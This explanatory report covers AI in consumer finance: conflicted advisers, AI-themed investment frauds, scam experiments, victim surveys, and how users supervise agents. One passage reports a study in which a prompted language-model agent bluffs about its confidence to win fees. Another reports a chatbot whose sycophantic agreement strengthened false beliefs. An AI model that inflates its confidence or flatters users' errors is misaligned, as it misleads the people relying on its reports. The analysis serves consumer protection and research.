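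The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure does not tell them whose interests the AI serves. Some financial rules go further. In the United States, brokers must act in a customer's best interest, and disclosure alone does not satisfy that duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would breach the duty.

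Greubel and colleagues propose that firms check for this directly. If two products offer equivalent benefits, but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, the firm should not recommend the inferior one unless it records a reason specific to the customer. This would protect people who cannot spot the bias themselves, but only when one product is at least as good in every circumstance. Few choices between, say, shares and bonds are that clear.

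### An agent that overstates its own confidence

An AI agent can also have an interest in winning the work itself. In the game by Arghal and colleagues, for example, the agent earns its fee even when it fails. Each round has five steps:

1. The user starts with beliefs about how likely the agent is to be honest and how likely it is to be able.
2. The agent receives a task and privately learns its chance of success, which is 85 per cent if the task is easy for it and 15 per cent if it is hard. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one 20 per cent.
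3. The agent reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent sends whichever report it expects to earn more in fees.
4. The user works out the chance of success given the report, using Bayes' rule, and either delegates the task or does it herself.
5. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds and updates her beliefs about it again. Otherwise she has only the report to go on.

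Suppose a completed task is worth $100 to a user, the agent's fee is $10, and doing the task herself takes effort she values at $50. These are the proportions Arghal and colleagues used in their main experiment. She gains $50 by doing the task herself, and expects to gain 100*p* − 10 dollars by delegating to an agent with a chance of success *p*, so she should delegate only if *p* is above 0.60. If all agents were honest, a high report would mean a 0.85 chance of success and an expected gain of $75 from delegating.

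Now suppose that half of agents are honest, half are able, and the two traits are unrelated. Out of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Honest and strategic agents alike report high confidence on the easy ones. If strategic agents always bluff, they also report it on the 25 hard tasks they receive. Only 50 of the 75 high reports are then true, and the chance of success after a high report is

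(50/75) × 0.85 + (25/75) × 0.15 ≈ 0.617.

This is still just above 0.60, so the user delegates, but she expects to gain only $51.67. The bluffing has reduced the benefit of delegating after a high report from $25 to $1.67.

Suppose the task then fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is honest falls from 50 to 13 per cent, and the chance that it is able falls from 50 to 36 per cent. If she receives a high report in the next and final round, she will put the chance of success at 45 per cent and do the task herself. If the agent had succeeded, the chance that it is able would have risen to 75 per cent, but the chance that it is honest would still have fallen to 46 per cent, because strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones.

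A strategic agent with a hard task has to weigh the fee now against the fee in the next round. If it bluffs, it earns $10 immediately and has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding, which would keep the user's trust and earn it another $10, so it expects $11.50 in total. If it truthfully reports low confidence, it earns nothing now, but the user concludes that it is honest and it can expect $10 in the next round. Bluffing is better for the agent if it values the two fees equally. If it places less than about 46 per cent of the total weight on the first fee, always bluffing is no longer its best strategy, and in equilibrium it bluffs only some of the time.

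Gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, played the agent in their experiment. It was prompted to act as a strategic agent and maximise its total payoff. This gave the model a reason to bluff, so the 56 per cent bluffing rate reported earlier does not show that commercial assistants inflate their confidence unprompted.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72 per cent of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always bluff. Its stated payoffs implied that the user would delegate after a high report only 68 per cent of the time, when she would in fact always have done so. With the most misleading wording of the prompt, the loss to a user who took the reports at face value rose from the 68 per cent reported earlier to 85 per cent. A company could therefore use instructions that users never see to change how much its agent exaggerates.

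Real users could fare worse than the mathematical rule used to model them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. A user who updates that slowly after a failure keeps trusting a bluffing agent longer, so the agent gains more from bluffing. But she might also be slow to trust it in the first place, and no one has yet tested the game with people.

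### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The persuasiveness that makes a self-interested chatbot harmful can also make an honest one useful. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it explanations from finance professors to correct common financial misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts the market. Participants rated ten misconceptions from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), without being told they were false, and then discussed with the chatbot the one they believed most strongly.

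In the first of three experiments, participants discussed a misconception and a neutral statement with a chatbot. Their belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than their belief in the neutral statement, and those who returned ten days later still showed a change. Beliefs in the misconception moved towards zero without reaching disagreement, so the chatbot made people doubt it more than it persuaded them of the opposite.

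The second experiment tested whether the chatbot needed to be told to correct people. With that instruction, belief in the misconception fell by about 49 points compared with a group that did an unrelated task. When the researchers told the chatbot only to discuss the belief, average belief hardly differed from that group's. But belief rose by at least five points in 27.6 per cent of these participants, compared with 10.8 per cent of those who did the unrelated task. Writing down their own reasons for the belief, without any AI, also strengthened it for some people, but for fewer than discussing it with the chatbot did.

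GPT-4o's inconsistency is a possible cause. When Ross and colleagues asked it five times how far it agreed with each statement, it agreed with several of the misconceptions on average, and its answers sometimes switched between agreement and disagreement. Some participants may therefore have discussed a false belief with a chatbot that agreed with it. In Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, an article for MIT, So also blames sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users. He reports that an off-the-shelf chatbot had essentially no more effect than a text box for reflecting on their belief. This result comes from one model with one set of instructions, and newer models may object more often.

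The comparison between the two chatbots was also uneven. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, and some of its advantage may have come from that. The researchers also dropped 24 per cent of the people who used the correcting chatbot, partly for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1 per cent of those who used the discussing chatbot. If the dropped participants had not changed their beliefs at all relative to the control group, the average effect would still have been about 37 points. The uneven exclusions therefore probably exaggerated the benefit but are unlikely to explain all of it.

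How much people learned also depended on how credible they found the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants with less financial knowledge tended to find it more credible and changed their beliefs more. In the third, explanations pitched well below a participant's level of knowledge were 28.7 points less effective than explanations that matched it, and participants rated them less convincing. The people who most need correcting may therefore be the easiest to correct, but also the easiest for a self-interested adviser to mislead. All three experiments measured stated beliefs, so they don't show whether anyone later invested differently.

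## Investment frauds that promise AI profits

Unlike the biased chatbot that advised investors, the AI in an AI-themed scam often doesn't exist. The fraudster offers a share in the profits of a system that supposedly trades shares, currencies or crypto-assets. The victim gets no answers from the system that she could use to judge its competence, and nearly everything she knows about it comes from the fraudster.

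### How the pitch works

In April 2026, Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2026), published the words of two suspected scam adverts from social media. One is for a trading system called Deep Blue, also the name of the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The narrator claims that the system predicts share prices to the penny with 85 per cent accuracy and finds opportunities that human traders would never see. An employee called Sarah supposedly deposited $500 on a Monday and had $1,247 by Thursday, a rate of growth that would give her about $4.7 million within a month.

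The claim of superhuman prediction makes such returns easier to believe. Most people would dismiss a human fund manager who offered to double their money in three days, because they have some idea of what fund managers can do. They know less about what an AI can do, and they have heard true stories of AI beating experts at other tasks.

AI's reputation for being hard to understand also gives the seller an excuse not to explain anything. The narrator presents it as a selling point that Sarah didn't even know which shares the system was trading. Clients would be suspicious of a human adviser who wouldn't tell them what he had bought, but many people expect not to understand an AI. Honest firms can also struggle to explain a complex model, so a vague account of the algorithm is weak evidence of fraud, much weaker than a vague account of who holds the money.

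In the other advert, the narrator promises automatic trades around the clock with "no coding, no gurus". If trading needs no skill, viewers who know nothing about it have less reason to stay away. Those who invest also take no part in the trading, so they are unlikely to notice if no trades are made.

Once she has paid, the seller offers proof on a web dashboard that shows her balance growing. A long run of winning days will persuade her that the AI is good if she considers only how well it trades, but it should also make her suspect fraud. Suppose a genuine, very good trading bot makes money on 60 per cent of days, with each day independent of the others. It would win 20 days in a row about once in 27,000 attempts, whereas a fraudster can display such a run every time. An investor who first put the chance of fraud at one in 1,000 should therefore raise it to about 96 per cent after seeing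 the run. That figure would be much lower if bots that hardly ever lose were common, but someone who owned such a bot would have little need for her $500.

### Mirror Trading International

In 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and some currency trading, sued the South African company Mirror Trading International and Cornelius Steynberg, who ran it, over one of these frauds. The company took at least 29,421 bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States and from others around the world, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Restitution and Other Equitable Relief* (2023). The company, by then in liquidation, agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

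The bitcoin were worth more than $1.7 billion at the end of March 2021, or about $59,000 each. The price had risen several-fold over the preceding months, so people who joined earlier had paid in bitcoin that was worth far less at the time.

Steynberg advertised on platforms including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. He told people that they could join with as little as $100 and no trading experience, and that the company's bot made 10 per cent a month and had only ever had one losing day. At 10 per cent a month, $100 grows to $314 in a year and about $3,090 in three. Anyone who owned such a bot could turn $1 million of his own money into $97 million in four years without recruiting customers.

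Steynberg began promoting the AI after human traders had failed. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Restitution, Disgorgement and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes his testimony to a South African regulator that human traders lost about 80 per cent in June 2019: "So I got rid of them and got the software working for us". The company told members that a new trading system would recover their losses. It said that licensing restrictions prevented it from using the system on individual accounts, so members would have to move their money into a single pool. Those who agreed no longer had their own accounts at the broker to check the company's claims against. From August 2019, Steynberg said that a high-frequency AI bot was trading the pool, along with a head trader and a team.

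Members could instead log in to a "back office" that showed their daily profits. The court found that these figures came from a demo account, which simulates trades without using any money, and that the company had deleted the losing trades. Only 1,847 of the 29,421 bitcoin, about 6 per cent, reached the real trading account. Steynberg placed many of the trades there himself, on a mobile device, and the account lost 567 bitcoin. He took the rest of the bitcoin for himself, except for some that he paid to members as supposed profits and bonuses.

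Members who checked with the broker helped uncover the fraud. In June 2020, some of them complained that the trades in their reports did not match the live trades in the pool. The broker blocked the account within days and froze it as fraudulent that August. Steynberg then told members that the pool had moved to another broker, which he had apparently invented, and was still earning large profits.

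Members could also have found a problem by adding up the promised shares. According to the CFTC, the company said that 40 per cent of each day's profits went to members, 20 and 5 per cent to two groups of recruiters, 25 per cent to the trader and 10 per cent to the company. Those shares total 100 per cent, leaving nothing for the 10 per cent bonus that the company also promised for referring a new member.

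These bonuses make it hard to tell how much money people invested because they believed in AI. The company encouraged members to recruit friends and family, and some people may have trusted the person who recruited them more than the bot. In the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African Company to Pay Over $1.7 Billion* (2023), the agency's head of enforcement described the fraud as a classic multilevel marketing scam with a modern promise. The agency also warned that victims may recover nothing, because wrongdoers often lack the money to pay.

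### Cryptoaiml

In a more recent American case, the alleged fraudsters combined the AI claim with famous names and a promise to cover losses. On 29 September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two entities behind Cryptoaiml, a crypto trading platform. The SEC alleges that they took about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors between August 2024 and March 2025, according to *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

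The SEC alleges that the fraudsters ran WhatsApp groups, including one called "Citadel AI Community", where they posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that supposed fellow investors posted about their big gains. Customers saw their balances rise on a dashboard, but no trading took place.

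The group's organisers said that their AI's trading signals were 98 per cent accurate. Even if this were true, investors who followed the signals could still lose money. If 98 trades gain $1 each and two lose $60 each, the signals are right 98 per cent of the time, but the investor loses $22.

They also told some members that "Citadel Securities" would bear up to 90 per cent of their trading risk. Like the FCA investors' false belief that they would be compensated, this promise makes an offer look worth taking even if it has a low chance of success. An investor might pay even if she thought the AI was usually wrong, so this part of the fraud relies on her trust in the guarantee rather than in AI. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports a similar pitch in another SEC case that year. A trader allegedly promised investors guaranteed profits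 of over 100 per cent from AI bots and told them that federal deposit insurance protected their money.

Cryptoaiml's website also appeared to have official approval. Its operators had filed a Form D, a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption from full registration. Such a filing shows only that someone submitted it, but the operators told investors that the SEC had certified the platform. The executive named on the form does not appear to exist. In August 2026, the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) announced charges against 38 other entities for allegedly using false filings to pass as legitimate investment advisers.

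Cryptoaiml customers who tried to withdraw their money were allegedly told that their accounts were "locked" or "frozen" and that they had to pay more to unlock them. Someone who believes a false balance of $80,000 is real may think it worth paying $5,000 to get the money out.

### What regulators advise

Regulators have warned about these frauds for several years. ASIC (2025) listed false claims about AI trading bots as a trend among the scam websites it was removing. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, an undated alert, gives "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!" as a typical claim. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, issued the alert jointly with the SEC and North American state and provincial regulators.

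The usual advice to look up an offer online has become less reliable. ASIC (2026) later warned that scammers now use AI to build networks of fake websites, reviews and news articles, so a victim who searches for the scheme's name finds what looks like confirmation. They may also quote a real firm's licence number or pay out small profits to build trust. The table combines the regulators' advice with lessons from the two cases.

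| What the seller offers as proof | Why it proves little | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| A long record of winning trades | The seller can invent trades or delete the losing ones | Ask the broker directly whether the account and trades are real |
| A rising balance or a small early payout | The seller controls the display and can pay with other victims' money | Find out who holds the money, and whether they are independent of the seller |
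| A licence number or official filing | The seller may have copied or falsified it | Match the name, number and web address to the regulator's own register |
| A famous person or firm | Scammers steal names and fake videos | Contact the person or firm using details found independently |
| Good reviews and news articles | Scammers can generate them in bulk | Ask a licensed adviser who has no link to the offer |

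None of these checks depends on knowing how good AI is. By contrast, the CFTC warns in a customer advisory that AI "can't predict the future or sudden market changes". This is sound as a warning about guaranteed profits but too broad if taken literally, since AI systems do forecast some things well. A reader who knows this may dismiss the whole warning. It is safer to ask why someone with a machine that reliably makes money would sell strangers access to it for $100.

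Regulators' figures don't show how fast AI-themed scams are growing. ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, up from 6,915 the year before, but the total includes phishing links, and ASIC had also stepped up its efforts. In Britain, Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) reports a rise in scams "involving AI", which could include AI-assisted scams as well as AI-themed ones.

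### The Ontario scam experiment

In a 2024 experiment, the Ontario Securities Commission tested how people respond to such offers. It gave each of 2,010 Canadian adults a simulated $10,000 and a mock social media feed with six investment offers. Three were legitimate and three were fraudulent, and each set included a fund traded on a stock exchange, an automated investment adviser and a cryptocurrency. Participants had to invest the whole sum, and part of their pay depended on how their investments performed over 12 simulated months.

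The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw ordinary scams based on real posts, with urgent language, unrealistic returns and mistakes in grammar or formatting. The other three saw versions that the researchers had improved with cheap or free AI tools. One of these three groups got no help, and another first saw an inoculation post, which showed an example scam and listed its warning signs. The third had a simulated browser plug-in that marked risky offers in yellow or red and showed the estimated probability that each was a scam.

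| Group | Participants | Average amount in fraudulent offers | Average final value of all investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scams | 480 | $4,361 | $6,485 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 | $5,373 |
| AI-enhanced scams, after inoculation | 511 | $4,771 | $6,014 |
| AI-enhanced scams, with browser warning | 489 | $3,682 | $7,266 |

People put 9 percentage points more of their money into the AI-enhanced scams than into the ordinary ones, an increase of 22 per cent. One passage of the report gives 2 per cent instead, but the averages show that this is a misprint. Someone who split the money evenly across all six offers would have put $5,000 into scams. The group that saw AI-enhanced scams without help put in slightly more than that.

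Inoculation cut investment in the AI-enhanced scams by 5 percentage points, or 10 per cent, which offset a little over half of the increase that the AI enhancements had caused. It reduced the share of people who invested in at least one scam by only 4 per cent, so most of those it helped probably invested less in scams rather than avoiding them altogether. Participants saw the inoculation post just before they invested, and the median participant finished the experiment in five and a half minutes, so the benefit might be smaller for someone who sees a scam weeks later. The Ontario Securities Commission cites an American study in which educational videos cut people's willingness to invest in fraudulent offers by 44 per cent, but the effect faded over six months unless people received a reminder.

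The browser warning worked better, cutting investment in the scams by 17 percentage points, or 31 per cent, and the share of people who invested in any scam by 18 per cent. But the researchers chose in advance which offers the plug-in would flag, including all three scams. A real plug-in would miss some scams, and the Commission notes earlier research in which people found unlabelled posts more believable when other posts carried warnings.

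The plug-in also flagged one legitimate offer as a medium risk. Based on the published averages, people with the plug-in put about $1,057 into that offer, compared with about $2,631 into each of the two unflagged legitimate offers. This was close to the average of about $1,227 they put into each scam. The legitimate offers were not identical, so differences in their appeal may explain some of the gap. Still, the pattern suggests that people mostly followed the flags instead of using them as a reason to examine the offers, so their protection depended on the plug-in being right.

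### Whether the promise of AI attracts money

The 22 per cent increase does not measure the effect of believing in AI, because the researchers changed several things at once. For the fund, they used AI to correct the grammar and make the wording more persuasive. For the cryptocurrency, they made a polished video in which a supposed industry expert recommended it. Only the third offer, a trading algorithm, relied on the promise of AI, and its ordinary version already advertised an automated adviser or trading bot. The experiment did not compare the same offer with and without a claim about AI. By this report's definitions, it tested mostly AI-assisted scams and one AI-themed scam.

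Comparing participants by financial knowledge gives results consistent with the idea that better presentation explains much of why the AI-enhanced scams drew more money. Participants who answered all three questions on a short financial quiz correctly put $3,930 into the ordinary scams, while those who got none right put in $5,104. With the AI-enhanced scams, the amounts were much closer, at $5,379 and $5,789. Knowledgeable people may have used clumsy writing as a warning sign, which AI removed by cleaning up the text. However, the groups were small, and the Ontario Securities Commission treats such comparisons only as leads for further research.

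The size of the effect outside the laboratory is also uncertain. Participants could not keep their money in cash, as a wary person normally would, and they had little of their own to lose. But the researchers did not use deepfakes of real people, and AI tools have improved greatly since 2024.

To isolate the effect of promising AI, researchers would have to show two groups the same fraudulent offer, changing only whether it credits the trades to an AI or to human traders. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. The nearest evidence is the Commission's earlier experiment, in which people followed investment suggestions from an AI and from a human about equally closely. If that result carries over to scams, the AI label may make little difference on average.

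A fraudster could still profit from using the word "AI" in an advert even if it lowered viewers' average trust. If the word made 900 of 1,000 viewers slightly more suspicious but ten much more eager to invest, the fraudster might take more money. A test of the word's effect would therefore need to measure how much people pay as well as how much they trust the offer.

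## What surveys of fraud victims show

Surveys of fraud victims could show whether people who expect a lot from AI lose more real money, which neither court cases nor the Ontario experiment can do. In one of the few attempts, published in June 2026, researchers concluded that Americans interested in AI financial advice were less likely to lose money to fraud, but in their raw counts this group was more likely to have lost money. The main official loss figures from the US, Britain and Australia don't help much, since they don't show how many victims paid because of a promise about AI.

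### Interest in AI advice and fraud losses

*AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* (Chawla, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2024 National Financial Capability Study, a survey of 25,539 American adults. When asked whether they would be interested in getting financial advice from AI, 20 per cent said yes, 59 per cent said no and 21 per cent were unsure, according to Investment Executive. People who believed that a financial fraud had targeted them in the past year also reported whether they had lost money. Of the 3,689 who gave a usable answer, 1,644 had lost money.

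The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how interest in AI advice related to the odds of losing money, holding income, employment, marital status, sex and willingness to take financial risks constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40 per cent chance means odds of 40/60, or 0.67. The estimated odds of losing money for people interested in AI advice were 0.596 times the odds for people who weren't. If 40 per cent of the uninterested people lost money, about 28 per cent of otherwise similar interested people would.

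This apparent advantage shrank as people became more overconfident about their knowledge of finance. To measure overconfidence, Chawla and colleagues compared how people rated their own knowledge, from 1 to 7, with their score on a seven-question quiz. They expressed each number in standard deviations from its average and subtracted one from the other:

overconfidence = (self-rating − 4.89) / 1.39 − (quiz score − 3.03) / 1.71.

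The highest possible value is about 3.29, for someone who rates herself 7 and gets every question wrong. The measure only ranks people against each other, so someone who rates herself 7 and gets every question right scores −0.80 and counts as underconfident.

Each extra unit of overconfidence multiplied the odds ratio for interest in AI by 1.162. At an overconfidence score of *x*, the ratio is therefore

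0.596 × 1.162^*x*.

It reaches 1, where the two groups have equal odds, at *x* ≈ 3.45, just above the top of the scale. The table applies the published estimates, assuming that 40 per cent of uninterested people with a score of 0 lose money.

| Overconfidence score | Odds ratio for interest in AI | Chance of loss, not interested | Chance of loss, interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.44 | 39% | 22% |
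| 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 41% | 36% |
| 3.29 (maximum) | 0.98 | 42% | 41% |

Chawla and colleagues suggest that overconfident people who are willing to use AI may be a particularly high-risk group. In the published estimates, their risk is higher than that of less confident people who are also willing to use AI, but no higher than that of equally overconfident people who are unwilling. However, the overconfidence score at which the willing and unwilling groups would have equal odds is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.024 to 1.318, and at the upper end that score would be about 1.9, which some people reach.

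### A conflict with the raw counts

These estimates have a more serious problem. The paper also reports the unadjusted number of people in each group who lost money.

| Interested in AI advice | Lost money | Lost nothing | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 560 | 439 | 56% |
| No, unsure or no answer | 1,084 | 1,606 | 40% |

The odds of losing money were 1.89 times as high for interested people as for everyone else, but in the regression they were 40 per cent lower. Chawla and colleagues don't explain the difference.

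Adjusting for other factors can reverse a result, but here those factors would have to account for a threefold difference in odds, and most of their estimated effects are small. For example, people who want AI advice may also take more risks, and risk-takers lose more. But scoring three points higher on the ten-point risk scale would raise a person's odds by only about 13 per cent.

Missing answers are also an unlikely explanation. The regression left out 733 of the 3,689 people, probably including many who were unsure about AI advice. Even if all 733 had come from the second row of the table and lost nothing, the interested group would still have had slightly higher odds of loss.

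The ratio may be inverted. If the software treated interested people as the baseline, 0.596 describes the uninterested, and the ratio for interested people is 1/0.596, or 1.68, which is fairly close to the raw 1.89. The results for sex fit this explanation. In the raw counts, 43 per cent of the men and 47 per cent of the women lost money, but the regression gives men the higher odds. Inverting that ratio also brings it close to the raw figure. This is only circumstantial evidence of a coding error, and confirming it would require rerunning the analysis.

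If the ratio is inverted, people interested in AI lost money more often than others at every possible level of overconfidence. Whether the gap widened or narrowed as overconfidence rose would depend on whether the multiplier is inverted too. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study is poor evidence of whether interest in AI protects people from fraud or endangers them.

### What the study could not measure

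Even a corrected analysis would provide little evidence about overtrust in AI, because the survey didn't ask how accurate people thought AI was, and those who reported fraud may never have used it. The question covered every kind of fraud, so a loss could have come from a fake parcel-delivery message as easily as from a trading bot. Overconfidence about finance also differs from overconfidence in AI, and a person who overrates her own knowledge may well underrate a chatbot's.

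The survey also missed victims who didn't yet know they had been defrauded. A member of Mirror Trading International who still believed the false profits on her dashboard would have said that no fraud had targeted her, so she would never have been asked about losses. Such victims may be common in investment fraud. In *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), the City of London Police report that many victims learned only during routine checks that their investments did not exist. In *Investors in the United States* (2025), the FINRA Foundation found that 89 per cent of American investors did not believe an investment fraud had targeted them, a figure it considered hard to reconcile with the number of fraudulent pitches online.

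In such a sample, people who are good at recognising scams can also look safer than they are. Suppose that scammers approach 100 people who are interested in AI and 100 who are not, and that ten in each group lose money. If 40 of the remaining 90 in the first group realise they escaped a scam, but only 15 in the second do, the survey would show loss rates of 20 and 40 per cent, although the real rate is 10 per cent in both. Some evidence suggests that recognition varies. InvestmentNews' *Advisors face an awareness gap* reports that people who could name imposter scams were more likely to say that scammers had targeted them, probably because they were better at spotting the pattern.

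### Whether fraud changes attitudes to AI

The losses also came before the survey, so they may have affected people's interest in AI. Heckman and Kumar (2026), in *Consumer Fraud Victimization and the Shift Toward AI Financial Advice*, set out to test this with data from the same study. They propose that people cheated by a human adviser may turn to algorithms because algorithms seem more impartial. The abstract of their conference talk gives no results.

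If they are right, fraud would increase the number of victims who want AI advice, and could produce the pattern in the raw counts even if interest in AI had never led anyone to lose money. But someone who lost her savings to a fake trading bot might instead want nothing more to do with AI, and a later survey would count her as uninterested. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask people about AI before they lost money and then follow them.

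Fraud may also change other traits that researchers treat as causes. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* found that victims became more willing to take financial risks than similar people who had not been defrauded. Chawla and colleagues adjusted for risk tolerance reported after the fraud, so they may have adjusted for an effect of the fraud.

### Confidence and other traits of victims

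Evidence is mixed on whether overconfident people are more likely to become fraud victims. In the study of older Americans, victimisation was associated with both overconfidence in one's financial knowledge and declining cognition. But in the National Financial Capability Study, victims rated their own knowledge slightly lower than people who had avoided a loss (4.79 against 5.09). They were still more overconfident on average, because their quiz scores were lower by a wider margin (2.76 against 3.51). Lack of knowledge may have been more of a problem for them than excess confidence.

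Fontes, Valdes and colleagues surveyed 1,004 American adults in September 2025 for *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (2026). Seventy-one per cent were confident that they could spot a financial fraud before it cost them money. Yet 63 per cent said they would definitely or probably invest in an opportunity that promised "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return every year" for five years. Investors and people earning over $100,000 were more confident than average, and also more likely to say they would invest.

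The question probably exaggerates how easily people fall for fraud. Respondents answered it before any mention of fraud, and some may have taken the guarantee as part of the hypothetical. If the guarantee were real, $1,000 would grow to about $3,050 and accepting would be sensible. Respondents also risked no money by saying yes, whereas a real investor would have to hand over money and might first look up the seller.

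In this survey, only 42 per cent of people who had lost money to fraud in the past year felt able to spot it, compared with 76 per cent of the rest. Losing money is a good reason to become less confident, so this gap doesn't show that confidence protects people, and a survey taken after the loss could miss overconfidence that helped cause it.

Financial knowledge does not reliably protect people from fraud. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2025) cites research in which people who knew more about finance were better at detecting fraud, but also a 2006 study in which victims of investment fraud scored higher on financial literacy than non-victims. In the paper's own analysis, financially literate investors traded more often and held more shares than overconfident ones, and earlier research had linked both habits to victims. Overconfident investors were,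 surprisingly, keener on checking the background of investment professionals. But sharing habits with victims doesn't show that either group lost more money to fraud.

Studies disagree about whether older or younger people are more at risk, partly because they count different frauds. Older people often have more money to lose. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people aged 60 or over made 14 per cent of the complaints that mentioned AI but accounted for 39 per cent of the losses.

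### Official figures on losses

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026) attributes the figures to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and reports that investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion. The true total is probably far higher because many victims never report fraud. According to the FINRA Foundation's *Patterns in Fraud Awareness* (2026), the FTC estimated that losses in 2024, including unreported fraud, were nearly $196 billion, almost 16 times the reported amount.

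In Britain, people reported losing £879.8 million to investment fraud in 2025, and the number of reports rose by 31 per cent to 34,673. The City of London Police note that criminals increasingly use AI-generated videos and deepfake endorsements, but they don't count these cases or mention scams in which AI is the product being sold. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) puts total reported scam losses in 2025 at A$2.18 billion, up 7.8 per cent, while losses to investment scams fell by 11.4 per cent to A$837.7 million. It breaks down total losses by type of scam, such as investment, romance and phishing, but has no category for AI.

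The FBI comes closest to recording a link with AI. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI related", with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, or about 7 per cent of the $8.65 billion in total reported losses to investment fraud. But the label covers any complaint with a reference to AI, so it could apply to victims who paid for a trading bot, saw a faked celebrity video, or merely suspected that a chatbot had written the messages they received.

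The $632 million includes frauds in which AI was only the scammer's tool, and leaves out losses by victims who bought a supposed AI system but didn't mention AI in their complaints, so actual losses to AI-themed scams could be higher or lower. In all of the FBI's examples of AI in investment scams, scammers use AI as a tool, for instance to generate thousands of different conversations and to imitate trusted people.

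The average loss in investment complaints that mentioned AI was about $145,000, compared with about $118,500 for all investment complaints. AI may have made some of these frauds more persuasive. But people who lost more may also have written longer complaints, which would be more likely to mention AI.

### A better survey question

To find out how much money people lose because of promises about AI, a survey could ask everyone who had invested in the past year: "Before you paid, did anyone tell you that AI would choose or make the investments?" Asking all investors, not just those who knew they had been defrauded, would include people who still trusted a fake account balance. Investigators would then have to check which investments were real. A separate question about faked voices, videos or messages would allow scams carried out with AI to be counted separately.

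Even if an investor says she was promised AI trading, that would not show that the promise persuaded her. The survey should therefore also ask what she thought of the AI when she paid, for example how many of every 100 trades she expected to be profitable. It should ask the same question of people who saw a similar offer and turned it down. If those who paid had expected much more of the AI, it would be more plausible that their belief in it led them to pay.

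This approach relies on memory, and people who have lost money may play down how much they once believed. A survey that recorded beliefs first and losses later would avoid this problem, but it would need to be very large. Only 6.4 per cent of people in the National Financial Capability Study reported losing money to any fraud in the past year, and probably few of those frauds involved a promise about AI.

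A cheaper first step would be to adapt the question Fontes and colleagues asked about the guaranteed 25 per cent return, telling half the respondents that an AI system generates the return and the rest that human traders do. This would supply the comparison missing from the Ontario experiment, though without real money at stake.

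## How people supervise AI agents that act for them

People who use a real AI agent give a working system access to their email, files or bank card, and risk it doing something they didn't want. This differs from the risk of buying a fake trading bot, which may not exist at all. Users can check a chatbot's advice before acting on it, but an agent's errors take effect at once, and some can't be undone. Outsiders may also influence the agent through the web pages and messages it reads.

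Such agents now reach ordinary consumers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse by making its Dots agentic*, reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI made them available to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as well as those who pay $100. But most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, whose agents edit files and run commands on their computers.

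### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the agent's next action. It protects users only if they read it and can tell what the action will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention. At the time, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026.

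Both careful and careless users can have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, users who refuse exactly the three unsafe ones will approve 97 per cent, but so will users who refuse three at random. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse. But people may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the rejection rate for plans doesn't measure the same kind of vigilance as the approval rate for requests.

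Many users also turn off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

### A test with planted commands

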